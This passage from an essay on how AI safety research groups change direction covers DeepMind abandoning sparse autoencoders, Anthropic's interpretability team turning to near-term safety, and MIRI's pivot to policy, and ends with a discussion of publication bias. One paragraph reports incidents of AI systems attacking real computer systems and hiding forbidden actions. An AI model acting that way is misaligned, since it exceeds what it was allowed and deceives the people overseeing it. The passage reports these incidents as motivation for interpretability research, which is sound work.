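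If Cammarata is right, DeepMind had good reason to move away from sparse autoencoders but drew too pessimistic a conclusion from their failure. The autoencoders might have failed because there was nothing to untangle. Researchers could then study the network's own neurons directly, and the ambitious programme might be feasible after all. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but it shows how a team can change its research programme after a tool fails without learning why it failed, leaving one of the programme's assumptions untested.

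### The same move at Anthropic, for different reasons

Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team has given much more attention over the past year to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also started work on new ways to describe how models think.

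Jack Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's. The DeepMind team had been pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn by reading the reasoning that models write out. Lindsey worries that this written reasoning is becoming less useful because models increasingly solve problems without it, and he cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. On this view, methods that look inside a model are becoming more urgent.

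He also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers have spent much of their time on this work. Anthropic therefore seems to have shifted mainly because of new capabilities and the trouble they caused.

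DeepMind's example may have helped, but the DeepMind team had itself thanked Lindsey in 2025 for shaping its thinking, and had discussed his approach at length. When researchers at two companies read each other's drafts and work with similar models, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be.

### MIRI stops relying on technical research

MIRI's change was larger than either laboratory's. For most of its history it tried to solve the alignment problem through mathematical and conceptual research. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations group, which had worked on the basic theory of rational agents.

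MIRI gave two main reasons. The first was disappointment with research, both its own and the field's. In December 2020 it said that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and its leaders also came to believe that the rest of the field was moving too slowly to succeed in time. The second was the public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, which made officials and voters more willing to discuss the danger than MIRI had expected.

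Given this order of events, the 2021 conversations are unlikely to have caused MIRI's turn to policy. MIRI's leaders were already deeply pessimistic when the conversations began, and their opponents were arguing for more hope in technical work. If those arguments had succeeded, MIRI would have had less reason to turn to policy. MIRI may have wanted a new strategy because its research had failed, and chosen policy because of the events of 2023.

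MIRI's change of strategy doesn't show that it drew the right lesson. A commenter on the announcement by Google DeepMind praised MIRI for changing strategy in response to evidence and arguments, but thought it had done so too slowly. Ngo agreed that MIRI and others of its generation had once aimed at a fundamental understanding of intelligence, and he still thinks this is possible. MIRI's failure is good evidence against the approaches it tried, but much weaker evidence that no other approach could succeed.

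### Sorting the causes

| Change | Probable main cause | What else contributed | Had a critic named the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky takes AI risk seriously (2012–2015) | Learning, through personal contact and the reception of a book, that experts had no strong hidden objection | Deep learning; more trust in effective altruists | MIRI's supporters disputed his view, but he found their replies weak |
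| DeepMind moves away from sparse autoencoders (2025) | Experiments | Earlier critics; a senior colleague; more capable models | Yes, Casper in 2023 |
| Anthropic turns to near-term safety (2026) | New capabilities and incidents | Perhaps DeepMind's example | Yes, but years earlier |
| MIRI turns to policy (2024) | The failure of its own research | The public reaction to GPT-4 | MIRI did not credit one |

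Arguments contributed most to these changes when they helped somebody work out what evidence to look for, and argument alone was not the main cause of any of them. Karnofsky's theory about silent experts led him to ask what AI researchers thought, and Casper's standard gave interpretability researchers a test that their tools could fail. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration who credited events after GPT-4 with changing their minds also fit this pattern.

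The table doesn't list funding as a cause, but it may still have mattered. People have good reason not to say that they changed their views to please their funders, and they may not realize that they did. The DeepMind team asked itself whether it had become pragmatic because it needed to prove its worth to Google, and answered no, but it would probably have given that answer either way. Better evidence about funding's influence would be a team that changed direction against its funder's interests, or several teams that changed direction soon after their funders did.

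A researcher's change of mind can also attract money. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing a possible acquisition of, or partnership with, Goodfire. If a deal puts more researchers on Cammarata's approach, others may cite that growth as evidence that he is right, but it would mainly show that one wealthy company found him persuasive.

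### Why published changes are a biased sample

A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, apparently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems because he doubted it would work. People are more likely to write about a change of mind if they can explain it well, and an experiment or an argument is usually easier to explain than a new group of friends or a loss of enthusiasm.

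Suppose half of all changes of mind come mainly from evidence and argument and half from social or personal causes. If researchers publish 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the first kind will make up 80% of published changes. A reader who treats the published accounts as representative will then overestimate how often researchers persuade one another.

Even Karnofsky, who tried to give a complete account of three changes of mind, had trouble identifying everything that had caused them. He wrote in less detail about the more general changes because their causes were harder to identify. He also wasn't sure why he had decided to think harder about MIRI in 2011, a decision that led to his 2012 critique.

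Ngo also used to not care whether researchers could know in advance that an alignment method would work. He mentioned in passing that he now does, but gave no reason. In the same discussion, Shah was surprised that Ngo put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%. Shah remembered Ngo arguing against Yudkowsky in 2021, but wrongly thought Ngo had since changed his mind. If people who have debated each other for years can make this mistake, outsiders can't reliably infer changes of mind from what researchers choose to write about.

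A survey could correct some of this bias by starting with a list of researchers rather than essays. It would ask each of them what they worked on two years ago, what they work on now and what caused any change, including jobs, colleagues and grants. The 2023 adversarial collaboration did something similar, and one participant gave no reason for lowering a forecast, which is the kind of answer that rarely becomes an essay. Researchers could make their answers easier to check by saying beforehand what would change their minds, as Christiano did with his Olympiad bet. Repeating the survey every year would also include people who heard the same criticism and carried on as before, since they almost never write about it.
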